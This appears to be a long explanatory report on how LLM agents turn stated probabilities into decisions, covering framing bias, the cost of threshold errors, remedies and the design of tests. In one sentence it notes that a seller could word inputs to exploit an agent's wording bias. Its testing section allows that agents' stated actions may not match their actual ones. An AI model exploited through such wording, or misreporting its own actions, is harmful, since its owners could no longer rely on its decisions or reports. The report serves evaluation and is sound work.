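In the contract experiment, the model decided just after writing its probability, so it could hardly have formed a new estimate in between. An agent acting on a monitor's report is in a similar position, because it already has the number. When the estimate and the decision come from separate prompts, a model has to form the estimate twice, and any difference between the two looks like a failure to act on its beliefs. This probably makes Pal and colleagues' results too pessimistic as a guide to how agents act on probabilities they are given.

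The contract results are also too optimistic because a model can choose its own threshold and still count as consistent, whereas an agent usually has to use a threshold based on its owner's costs. The matched prompts from Smolin and Wilder are the most relevant test of whether models can do this, and only the strongest models do well on them. Those models gave their probabilities and decisions in separate replies, so separating the two doesn't by itself prevent a close match.

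Model strength and the opportunity to reason before answering explain some of the remaining disagreement. GPT-4o misapplied explicit thresholds when it could reply only with a digit, while GPT-5.6 Terra applied them well after reasoning. Ge and colleagues found a similar split between conversational and reasoning models on gambles with stated odds. But GPT-5 gained little from extra reasoning in the medical tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, often bet against its own forecasts. No experiment has varied model strength, reasoning and the timing of the probability separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

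## When does inconsistency cost something, and what reduces it?

An agent can misread a probability every day and do no harm, provided that the error never changes its action. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, set a limit on the harm when it does. They use the Mozilla example from the first section. If b is the probability that a new change caused a failed test, the three possible responses cost, on average and in developer-hours:

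- dismissing the failure: 2b
- undoing the change: 1 − b
- asking a person: 0.25

Asking is therefore cheapest between 12.5% and 75%. Suppose the right probability is b but the agent acts on b′. The extra cost is zero unless one of these thresholds lies between b and b′. If one does, then

extra cost ≤ 3 × |b′ − b|.

The 3 is the largest gap between the rates at which the costs change with b, which are 2 for dismissing the failure and −1 for undoing the change. The actual cost is often well below this limit:

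| Right probability | Probability acted on | Best action | Action taken | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | Ask | Ask | None |
| 13% | 12% | Ask | Dismiss | 0.01 hours (36 seconds) |
| 70% | 80% | Ask | Undo | 0.05 hours (3 minutes) |
| 50% | 10% | Ask | Dismiss | 0.75 hours (45 minutes) |
| 80% | 10% | Undo | Dismiss | 1.4 hours (84 minutes) |

When the right probability is 70%, undoing the change has a 30% chance of wasting an hour, or 18 minutes on average. Asking would have taken 15 minutes. The agent loses an average of three minutes whether it reads the 70% as 80% or as 99%, because the loss depends on how far the right probability is from the 75% threshold.

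The rule covers a single final decision. An error that is harmless now can matter later if the agent updates the number. Suppose the agent reads a 50% probability that the change is at fault as 30%, then waits for another test result before deciding whether to ask a person. The result it gets is four times as likely if the change is at fault as if it isn't. The correct probability rises to 80%, so the agent should undo the change. But its own estimate rises only to 63%, so it asks a person instead and loses three minutes.

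Vatsa and Eiers also found errors near a threshold in real data. An early version of their triage program undid a change when it was most confident that the change was at fault. It was right in 51 of 71 such cases (72%), but undoing a change is worth the cost only above 75%. Correcting the weight it gave to each piece of evidence lowered the average cost per failure from $16.18 to $14.16 on 169 later failures. But the uncorrected version cost less in three of four simulations that covered more failures, so the benefit is uncertain.

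### Small shifts over thousands of decisions

Losing three minutes once is trivial, but such losses add up over many jobs. Mozilla's records contain 223,699 failed test jobs over 120 days. If one agent handled them all and made the three-minute mistake in 1% of cases, it would waste about 112 hours of developers' time.

The total also depends on whether the errors are all in the same direction. Suppose one agent reads every disk forecast two points too low, while another is equally likely to read each forecast two points too low or two points too high. With the $100 backup and its 10% threshold, the first agent never protects a disk with an 11% risk, but it correctly leaves a disk with a 9% risk unprotected. The second makes the wrong choice half the time in both cases. If the forecasts are spread evenly around the threshold, though, the two agents lose the same amount on average.

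A uniform bias is still worse in most practical settings, partly because random errors largely cancel in totals. If the owner of 1,000 disks adds up the risks to decide how many spares to order, the first agent's total is 20 failures too low, while the second's is typically off by less than one.

Repetition reduces random errors but not bias. If random variation makes an agent choose wrongly in 30% of runs, taking the majority of nine independent runs lowers the error rate to about 10%. But an agent with a strong bias gives the same wrong answer all nine times, which may make it look reliable. If the bias depends on wording, anyone who writes the text can exploit it. For example, a company selling backups could describe every disk in whichever wording makes the agent more cautious.

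The framing effect in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* is mostly a bias in one direction, since loss wording usually pushed the advice towards refusal. A monitor that always prints the chance of failure could push every decision towards refusal. Nobody would notice an inconsistency, because the agent would never see the other wording.

### Rewriting every probability in one form

*Probability canonicalization* means rewriting every stated probability in one standard form before the model decides. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* uses a sentence that gives the chance of a positive outcome, then the chance of no positive outcome. "60% chance of success" and "40% chance of not succeeding" both become a sentence giving a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of no success.

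The researchers compared this with what they call frame-robust prompting, which keeps the original wording and adds an instruction. The model has to identify both probabilities, base its advice on them and the facts rather than on positive or negative phrasing, and say if anything important is missing. They tested both methods on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Difference between gain and loss versions | Original wording | Added instruction | One standard form |
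|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in recommendation | 34.2% | 22.8% | 6.7% |
| Direct yes-no reversal | 0.52% | 1.56% | 0.35% |
| Increase in risk rating with loss wording | 0.363 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| Average gap in confidence rating | 0.477 | 0.400 | 0.145 |

The instruction removed about a third of the changes in recommendation, and canonicalization removed about four-fifths. The comparison is uneven, because the instruction left the model to deal with two different prompts, while canonicalization put the same sentence in both versions and made the prompts identical. Any difference that remained after canonicalization was therefore random variation. This is a good reason to use canonicalization, but it doesn't show that the model has become less sensitive to wording. Under the instruction, the model was also supposed to identify both probabilities first, but the answer format put the recommendation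 before the explanation.

The 1,152 comparisons in each condition come from only 32 scenarios. The researchers also knew where the probability was in each prompt and which event it described. An agent reading emails or incident reports would have to work out both, and a program that attached "92%" to failure instead of survival would do more damage than the original wording. The method is safest where a tool already returns the probability in a labeled field.

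Consistent advice can still be wrong. The standard sentence always mentions success first, which might make the advice too favorable in every case. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because most of its scenarios leave out the payoffs and so have no correct answer.

A simpler remedy is to state both complements. A monitor's developer could have it print "12% chance of failure, 88% chance of no failure", which rules out reading the 12% as a minimum. The evidence that this helps models is indirect. The standard sentence gave both figures, but it also made the two prompts identical, and a sentence giving only the chance of failure would have done the same. To isolate the effect, an experimenter would have to keep both figures and vary something else, such as which comes first. In people, DeKay found that framing effects can persist even when both options are fully described.

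### Warning the model about biases

Bini and colleagues tested several prompt instructions on their 12 older models, and even the most successful helped only slightly. It was a single sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, which weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs, though the statistical support for the belief result was weaker. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share on preference questions by 3.9 points.

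On three questions based on prospect theory, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which did not clearly improve on the single sentence. They also tried summarizing the biases that Kahneman and Tversky had described in people and then telling the models to avoid them. This lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like ones by about 20.

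Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. The models may also have imitated the behavior described in the summary, because most of it explains what people do and only the last sentence is an instruction to do otherwise. The four-step procedure called for a utility function in which each extra dollar matters less than the last, but didn't specify which one. Newer models may handle both prompts better, so the result is mainly a reason to test a warning before relying on it.

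*CogBias*, from April 2026, also found that how well debiasing prompts work depends on the bias. The prompts made GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B much less likely to choose whichever option came first. On judgment tasks, which included base rates and anchoring (being influenced by an irrelevant number), accuracy was 4.4 points lower with the debiasing prompt than in the biased condition used for comparison. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal state as it runs, worked better. It cut bias scores by 26% to 32%, but steering for judgment biases lowered Qwen's scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 points. Steering also requires access to the model's internals.

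### Reasoning first, or leaving the choice to code

Reasoning models reduce inconsistency more dependably when the prompt contains every number needed for a calculation. Ding and colleagues found that turning reasoning on in the prize-box task raised the share of ideal choices from 20% to 94%. GPT-5's changing advice suggests that reasoning helps less when the payoffs are missing.

Even when a model reasons first, it may choose less well than its own probability estimates would allow. Vatsa and Eiers simulated a coding job in which every move takes a known time and the true probabilities are known. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the probabilities from a one-page description. When a standard algorithm used those estimates to work out the best moves, the job took 29.9 minutes on average, the same as with the true probabilities. When Claude Opus 5.5 chose the moves itself by quick judgment, the job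 averaged 33.0 minutes. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 32.2 minutes when it reasoned about each move. Claude also wrote the simulated job, including its probabilities, so they may have been unusually easy for it to estimate.

This suggests having the model supply the probability or fetch it from a tool, and having ordinary code compare it with the threshold. For the disk, the code would back up if p × $1,000 is more than $100, where p is the probability of failure. If the code reads p directly from the monitor's "failure_probability" field, the wording around the number can't affect the choice.

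The evidence from Mozilla's real test failures is more mixed. The table gives average costs for the 169 failures whose rerun results were all available:

| Method | Average cost per failure |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B chooses, given the costs and probabilities | $13.23 |
| Rerun the test once, then ask a person | $13.23 |
| Code that also plans when to rerun a test | $14.16 |
| Code with the correct thresholds but no reruns | $16.49 |
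| Code that acts on the likelier outcome, with no reruns | $32.79 |

Code that used a 50% threshold instead of the correct thresholds doubled the cost, even with the same probabilities. But moving the decision out of the model brought no measurable gain. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen matched the simple rule's cost to the cent, probably because it usually followed that rule. On a separate sample, it started with a rerun in 612 of 631 cases. When Vatsa and Eiers simulated the missing results for all 1,173 failures, the code that planned its reruns cost less than Qwen, but they don't count this as evidence because a simulation can favor that code.

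Their most striking gains come from telephone support, where code that carried out a precomputed plan raised the number of tasks Qwen solved from 31 to 102 out of 114. This is weak evidence about how agents use probabilities, because Qwen still solved 97 tasks when the checks were done in random order. The agent mainly benefited from making every check before it gave up.

If code works out the decision, the code should usually carry it out too. In an earlier experiment by Vatsa and Eiers on fixing software, code suggested when the agent should stop but did not make it stop, and the agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions.

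Code can't correct a bad estimate, however. If the model supplies the estimate, the wording may already have shifted it. The estimate may also omit information available to the model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues found that models' actions reflected information about patients that their elicited probabilities didn't, and a rule that uses only the probability would discard that information. The loss is probably small for the best models in Smolin and Wilder's tests, whose stated probabilities contained most of the information that predicted their other answers.

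### Bayesian control, and who sets the costs

In a May 2026 position paper, Papamarkou and colleagues argue for extending this division of work to everything an agent does. They want the software that coordinates models and tools to be Bayes-consistent, meaning that it keeps a probability for whatever matters to the task, updates it with each new message, and chooses the action with the best expected result. The language models themselves need not reason this way.

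One of their examples is a system that writes code and wants to know whether it will pass all its tests. Each message from a tool changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^α.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the message if the code will pass, divided by the probability of seeing it if the code will fail. The exponent α reflects how far to trust the source. Suppose the code has a 50% chance of passing, and a safety checker gives a warning that is four times as common for failing code as for passing code. The warning lowers the chance to 20% if α is 1, but only to 33% if α is 0.5. A lower α suits tools that are unreliable or tend to repeat one another's mistakes.

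The same software can decide whether more information is worth buying. For a disk with a 12% risk of failure, the best immediate choice is the $100 backup. With a scan that perfectly predicted failure, the owner would need the backup only 12% of the time, at an average cost of $12, so the scan would be worth up to $88.

Papamarkou and colleagues give several reasons for putting these calculations outside the model. A model's confidence in its next word can differ from its confidence in the result of the task, and its updates often depart from Bayes' rule. Separate software also makes the costs explicit, so an owner can change them without retraining. They accept that prompting often works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that the software needs past records to estimate how informative each tool's messages are. Their examples are untested design sketches. The Mozilla results are a reason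 for caution, since a program built on similar principles did no better than a one-line rule on real outcomes.

The larger difficulty is that someone must specify how much time each choice would lose. Vatsa and Eiers assumed that asking a person takes 15 minutes. If it really takes 30, the thresholds move from 12.5% and 75% to 25% and 50%. An agent using the old thresholds would then ask a person about failures with a 20% or 60% chance of a real fault, even if it read every probability perfectly. Dismissing the failure at 20% and undoing the change at 60% would lose less time on average.

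Many tasks don't state any costs. Someone deciding whether to put $8,000 into a friend's startup may never have worked out how bad it would be to lose the money or the friendship. Papamarkou and colleagues propose treating costs as uncertain quantities and revising them from feedback. This works for simple cases. If losing a disk's data is equally likely to cost $500 or $1,500, the average is $1,000 and the threshold stays at 10%. But the agent still needs a source for those two figures, and it gets little feedback about rare disasters.

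They also suggest giving users a simple control, such as a confidence threshold. An owner may find it easier to say "back up above 10%" than to put a dollar value on the data, although that threshold implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. People's answers may also depend on how the question is worded, so the owner should see what the chosen threshold implies in dollars.

A rough range for the possible loss is sometimes enough to decide. At a 12% risk, a $100 backup is worth buying whenever the loss would exceed $833. The agent can buy it if the owner values the data at between $1,000 and $5,000, but should ask the owner if the range is $500 to $2,000, which includes values below $833.

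## How can an agent be tested for this?

Published results are a poor guide to any particular agent, because they vary with the model, its settings and the exact prompt. An owner can instead test the agent by giving it the same decision many times, changing one feature at a time, and counting how often it acts in each version.

### Writing the prompts

The disk backup works well as a test because its threshold is known. A base prompt could read:

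> According to the monitoring system, whose past forecasts have been accurate, this disk has exactly a 12% chance of failing this month. A backup costs $100. If the disk fails without a backup, the owner loses $1,000. There are no other consequences. Choose the action with the lower average cost: BACK UP or SKIP.

Each sentence closes off an excuse for a changed answer. "Exactly" rules out reading 12% as a minimum, the two amounts fix the threshold at 10%, and the last sentence rules out caution about risk. Each further version changes one feature and leaves the right action the same:

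| Feature | Base version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A disk has a 12% chance of failing | A payment has a 12% chance of being fraudulent, and a $100 check prevents a $1,000 loss |
| Complement | "12% chance of failing" | "88% chance of not failing" |
| Format | "12%" | "12 in 100" |
| Base rate | No other rate | Adds that 2% of the company's disks fail each month, and that the 12% already takes this into account |
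| Source | The monitoring system | An engineer whose past forecasts have been equally accurate |
| Delivery | The forecast is in the user's message | The monitoring system returns the same sentence when the agent calls it |

A pair can easily differ in two features by accident. If the tool returned "0.12" while the message contained "12%", the delivery pair would also test the format.

An agent that always backs up would pass all of these comparisons, so the tester needs to run each version at several risks below, at and above the 10% threshold, such as 4%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 20%. At exactly 10%, the two actions are equally good on average, so either is acceptable, but the agent should still back up equally often in both versions.

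The tester should also change the payoffs to check whether the agent adjusts its choices. If the loss falls to $500, the threshold rises to 20%, and the agent should stop backing up disks with a 12% or 15% risk. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses a measure of responsiveness that can be applied here. Suppose the agent backs up 90% of disks at those two risks when the loss is $1,000 and 40% when it is $500, a drop of 50 points. Suppose also that its rate drops by 5 points at risks of 4% and 8%, where it should skip the backup at either loss. Its responsiveness is 50 − 5, or 45 points. An agent that always followed both thresholds would score 100, and one that ignored the loss would score 0.

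In November 2026, Moon gave 12 versions of small open models a stated probability that an answer was correct and a threshold for giving it. The models had to pick an option immediately, without reasoning, and averaged 3.7 points on this scale. An agent can also score well below 100 because its choices change gradually around the right threshold.

Changing the payoffs can also expose a memorized answer. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 12 models in a bargaining game in which they could accept an offer or reject it for a known payoff. When the payoffs changed, only one model moved its acceptance threshold to match them. Another had no threshold under the original payoffs, and under the new ones it adopted the typical human threshold instead of the correct one.

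### Running them

Each run should be a new conversation, so that the agent can't copy an earlier answer. The tester should shuffle the versions together instead of finishing one before starting the next. Companies sometimes update hosted models without notice, and an update halfway through would otherwise look like an effect of the wording. The tester should also randomize the order of the two options. Chandramouli and Gernand randomized the order on every run and recorded the exact model version that answered.

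The test should use the same temperature and reasoning setting as the agent will use in practice. If the model writes out its reasoning, the prompt should ask for the reasoning before the choice, as Smolin and Wilder did.

A test should also count unusable replies. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which all 16 of a model's answers were readable, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If an agent refuses or rambles more often with one wording than another, dropping those replies could hide the effect of the wording or create a false one.

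### Counting changed answers

If the agent can also answer "uncertain", a tester can measure two rates. A *category change* is any difference between the answers to a matched pair, and a *direct reversal* is a switch between "back up" and "skip". Suppose that out of 100 pairs, the answers match in 70, exactly one answer is "uncertain" in 28, and the answers are opposites in 2. The category-change rate is then 30% and the direct-reversal rate is 2%.

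These rates mean little without a baseline, because answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. Suppose three runs with each wording give these answers:

- "12% chance of failing": back up, back up, uncertain
- "88% chance of not failing": uncertain, uncertain, skip

Pairing each run from the first list with each run from the second gives nine pairs, and the answers differ in seven of them (78%). But the answers also differ in two of the three pairs within each list (67%), so most of the apparent inconsistency is ordinary variation between runs. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* makes this comparison over 32 scenarios.

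When the agent has only two options, the gap in percentage points between the two wordings is more useful than the share of pairs in which its choices differ. If it backs up in 90 of 100 runs with one wording and 60 of 100 with the other, the gap is 30 points. An agent that chose at random with both wordings would disagree with itself in half of all pairs, but its gap would be about zero because the wording isn't causing the disagreement.

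An average gap can hide effects that cancel out. If the loss wording makes an agent 30 points more likely to act in half of the scenarios and 30 points less likely in the other half, the average is zero. Averaging the absolute gaps avoids this, but random variation between runs then inflates the result. If the wording had no effect and the agent acted 50% of the time, ten runs per version would still give an average absolute gap of about 18 points. The tester can estimate this inflation by comparing two batches of runs of the same prompt.

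A single accuracy score also doesn't show the direction of errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5 mini, that had almost the same balanced accuracy, 65% and 64%, on a test of when to call a tool. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, and Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

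### Finding the switching point

The most informative measure is the probability at which the agent switches from one action to the other. To find it, the tester can fit Smolin and Wilder's curve to the agent's choices, with the stated risk in place of the hidden value:

log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of the stated risk.

The log odds of acting are zero, meaning the agent is equally likely to act or not, when the log odds of the stated risk are −α/β. For example, if α is 13.2 and β is 6, then −α/β is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses the same ratio to find the threshold at which a model starts choosing the option that earns it the most points.

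The table shows an imaginary agent with a β of 6 for both wordings. It switches at 8% when the prompt gives the chance of failure and at 13% when the prompt gives the chance of no failure.

| Risk of failure | Backs up, failure wording | Backs up, no-failure wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 0% | 1 |
| 8% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| 10% | 81% | 14% | 67 |
| 12% | 94% | 37% | 57 |
| 15% | 99% | 73% | 26 |
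| 20% | 100% | 96% | 4 |

The switching points show that the wording moves the agent's threshold by five percentage points, so it mainly affects decisions about disks with risks near 10%. A tester who tried only 4% or 20% would conclude that the wording hardly matters, while one who tried only 10% would find a gap of 67 percentage points and might think that the agent can't handle probabilities at all. The switching points also show which wording is closer to the correct threshold, which can't be learned from the gap alone.

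The curve can give a switching point even if the agent never switches. In October 2026, Dong and colleagues fitted similar curves to open models' answers about whether using a tool was wise. With reasoning off, 21 models had switching points that seemed well determined, but nine of them answered "yes" less than half the time at every level of evidence, so their switching points came only from the shape of the fitted curve. A tester should report a switching point only if the agent acts in less than half of runs at one level of risk and more than half at another.

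Very consistent agents cause the opposite problem. If an agent never backs up at 8% and always does at 12%, the steepness of the curve has no upper limit, and the data only place the switch between 8% and 12%. Reporting that range and testing additional risks such as 9%, 10% and 11% is better than trusting a precise figure from the software.

A preference for a particular answer word can also shift the switching point. Suppose an agent tends to answer "no". It might switch to backing up a disk at 14% when asked "Should the disk be backed up?", but at 8% when asked "Should the backup be skipped?", where "no" means backing up. Averaging the two on the log-odds scale gives about 11%, which is a fairer estimate of the agent's threshold. When Dong and colleagues used reversed questions on 16 models, they found that four models' reluctance to act was mostly a preference for "no", while the other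 12 were still reluctant.

### How many runs are enough?

Finding no significant difference between two versions doesn't show that the agent is consistent. Suppose it backs up in 12 of 20 runs with one wording and 8 of 20 with the other. The gap is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data) of about −10 to 46 points. The difference isn't statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a gap of 40 points, which would be a serious fault. Twenty runs per wording are therefore too few to tell whether the agent is consistent.

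With enough runs, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. At 10,000 runs per version, rates of 51% and 49% give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, but few owners would care about a two-point difference.

To show consistency, the tester has to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and then show that the whole interval falls inside it. Chandramouli and Gernand chose 10 points, and fixed this limit in a written plan before most of their runs. They used three labels:

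- *swayed*, if the gap is at least 10 points and its interval excludes zero
- *within threshold*, if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 points
- *inconclusive*, in all other cases

The choice of 10 points is a judgment, and an owner can base it on money. At a 12% risk, skipping the backup costs $20 more on average than buying it. A 10-point gap would mean 100 more skipped backups for every 1,000 disks at that risk, adding an average of $2,000 in total costs.

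The number of runs follows from the width of the interval. If the agent acts at rates p₁ and p₂ in the two versions, with n runs of each, the interval extends on either side of the observed gap by about

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

If both rates are 50%, the expression under the root is 0.5/n. Setting the whole formula equal to 0.10 gives n = 1.96² × 0.5/0.01, or 192.1, so the tester needs 193 runs per version. Fewer are enough when the agent nearly always makes the same choice:

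| Rate in both versions | Runs per version for ±10 points | Runs per version for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 193 | 769 |
| 20% or 80% | 123 | 492 |
| 10% or 90% | 70 | 277 |

This formula becomes unreliable near 0% and 100%. Chandramouli and Gernand used a method by the statistician Robert Newcombe that is more reliable there. The interval for the 20-run example above comes from the same method.

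These figures are minimums, because they assume that the observed gap is exactly zero. With 193 runs per version and rates of 50%, a difference of one run would push the interval past 10 points. A perfectly consistent agent would get equal counts only about 4% of the time, so its result would nearly always be inconclusive. Giving it an 80% chance of passing takes about 526 runs per version.

### More scenarios, not just more runs

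Running one prompt thousands of times shows only how the agent responds to that prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against treating repeated answers from one model as if they came from separate people, since this makes the results look more precise than they are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompts.

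The difference can be large. Suppose the true effect of a wording varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the agent acts about half the time. A tester can afford 2,000 runs per version:

| Design | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|
| 4 scenarios, 500 runs each | 7.7 points |
| 100 scenarios, 20 runs each | 2.2 points |

With four scenarios, almost all the uncertainty comes from the choice of scenarios, so extra runs barely reduce it. But running each prompt only once is also a mistake. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that with a single run, the effect of a prompt can't be separated from random variation between answers.

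To calculate an interval that reflects both kinds of variation, the tester can draw scenarios at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original set. The sample includes every run of each scenario drawn. The tester draws several thousand such samples and records the average gap in each, and the spread of these averages gives the interval. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* drew 5,000 samples from its 240 scenarios.

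A full test of the disk decision might use 40 scenarios, each with its own story but the same payoffs. It would present each scenario in the base version and six changed versions, at six risk levels, and run each prompt 20 times. That makes 7 × 6 × 40 × 20 = 33,600 decisions, or 800 per version at each risk level. A small pilot would show whether the agent's answers vary enough to need that many decisions.

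The written plan should also specify how to combine the results. When Chandramouli and Gernand gave every topic equal weight, GPT-4.1 had a gap of 11 points at the two-card limit, and they labeled it "swayed." When they pooled all the versions, which gave some scenarios three times the weight of others, the gap was 5 points and the label changed to "within threshold." The plan should limit the number of comparisons or adjust for it. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons on a perfectly consistent agent, at least one 95% interval has a 64% chance of excluding zero.

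### Comparing a real event with an urn

The same method could be used for the missing test of whether a model acts on "30%" in the same way for different events. Drawing a ball at random from an urn is a neutral comparison because it has no associations with places or seasons.

In the urn version, a ball has exactly a 30% chance of being red. If it is red, the owner loses $1,000 unless they have paid $300 for protection. In the other version, an outdoor market has exactly a 30% chance of snow, with the same loss and price. Protection breaks even at 30% in both. The tester then varies the probability from about 10% to 50% and compares the points at which the agent starts buying protection.

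The test has to state the probability equally exactly in both contexts, because people decide differently when they know the odds than when they know them only partly, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg first documented. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) provides human data on such choices. Models can react even more strongly than people. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models nearly always preferred an urn with a known 50/50 mix to one with an unknown mix. If the urn held "30 red balls out of 100" and the forecast was "about 30%", a model might treat them differently simply because only the first is exact. The first is also a count and the second a percentage, so both versions should give "exactly 30%".

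One real event isn't enough, because it differs from an urn in many ways. The test needs an event that fits its setting and one that fits less well, such as snow in the Colorado mountains and snow in Dallas. The second event must still be believable. A 30% chance of snow in Miami would give the model good reason to doubt the forecast. The three switching points could then form several patterns:

| Snow in Colorado | Urn | Snow in Dallas | Likely explanation |
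|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 35% | The model treats the same number as a higher risk when the event fits the setting |
| 25% | 30% | 25% | The model is more cautious about real events in general, perhaps because it imagines other losses |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | The model is consistent but buys protection too readily |

The top row shows the pattern we would expect from Windschitl and Weber's work on people. However, the same pattern could also appear if the model adjusted the forecast because snow is more common in Colorado. To make that adjustment hard to justify, the prompt should state that the forecast already accounts for place and season, and that past forecasts have been equally accurate for both places.

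The tester can also use separate conversations to ask the model for the probability of snow. Yamin and colleagues note that asking people for a probability can change what they do next, and that separate conversations avoid this with models. If the model answers 30% for both places but has different switching points, that would suggest the difference arises when the model acts, unless it merely copied the number from the prompt.

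The tester should repeat the comparison at low probabilities, where Bilgin and Brenner found that context affects people most. If protection costs $50, the threshold is 5%, and the tester can vary the risk from 1% to 12%. The test also needs many pairs of events, because a result for snow might apply only to snow.

### Ways a test can mislead

Models may have seen famous problems, such as Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in training. Ge and colleagues used gambles similar to the classic ones but with different numbers. Changing the story as well is safer, since a model might recognize a familiar problem despite new numbers. Including one famous problem alongside the new ones would show whether the agent treats it differently.

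Explicitly offering the option to abstain can change the results more than changing the stated probabilities does. Moon asked small open models trivia questions and told them to answer only if their chance of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. A tester who saw only the 91% might have thought the models were carefully following the rule.

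If the agent can refer decisions to a person in actual use, the test should include that option and give it a price. Suppose an engineer charges $60 to determine whether the disk will fail. If p is the probability of failure, asking costs an average of $60 plus $100 × p, because the owner buys the $100 backup only if the disk is going to fail. Asking is the cheapest option when the risk is between 6.7% and 40%, so the test can score "ask" as right or wrong, like the other answers. A second set of prompts without this option would show whether the agent's preference between backing up and skipping also changes.

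Changing the event can introduce stakes that the prompt doesn't mention. A model may treat a fraudulent payment as a crime to stop, or a medical device failure as a danger to life, even if the prompt puts the loss at $1,000. Testers can check for this by setting the probability to 0%. An agent that still pays for protection is either responding to something other than the stated risk or misreading the prompt. Unstated stakes could still affect an agent that passes, because they may matter only when the event is possible.

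Switching reasoning off makes a test cheaper, but the results may not apply to an agent that uses reasoning. Testing both settings is worthwhile if the agent sometimes answers without reasoning to save time or money.

Answers to a single question are also weak evidence of how a working agent would behave. A model that chooses BACK UP from two options might behave differently when it has to notice the forecast among other tool outputs and start the backup itself. Dong and colleagues found that how readily a model chose to act in their yes-or-no questions didn't consistently predict how readily it acted in other tests. Smolin and Wilder limited their experiments to single decisions and left longer tasks for future work.

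A more realistic test would give the agent a maintenance job in a sandbox, a closed copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. The monitoring tool would give the forecast several steps before the decision, and the tester would count the backups the agent actually made, not the ones it said it would make or had made. These runs are slower, so the tester can first use the single-question test to find the risk levels at which the agent is likely to switch between making a backup and skipping it, then concentrate the sandbox runs there. The tester should also read the agent's notes. If the agent recorded the forecast as "unlikely" and later skipped the backup, the problem may be that it didn't keep the number, rather than how it made the decision.
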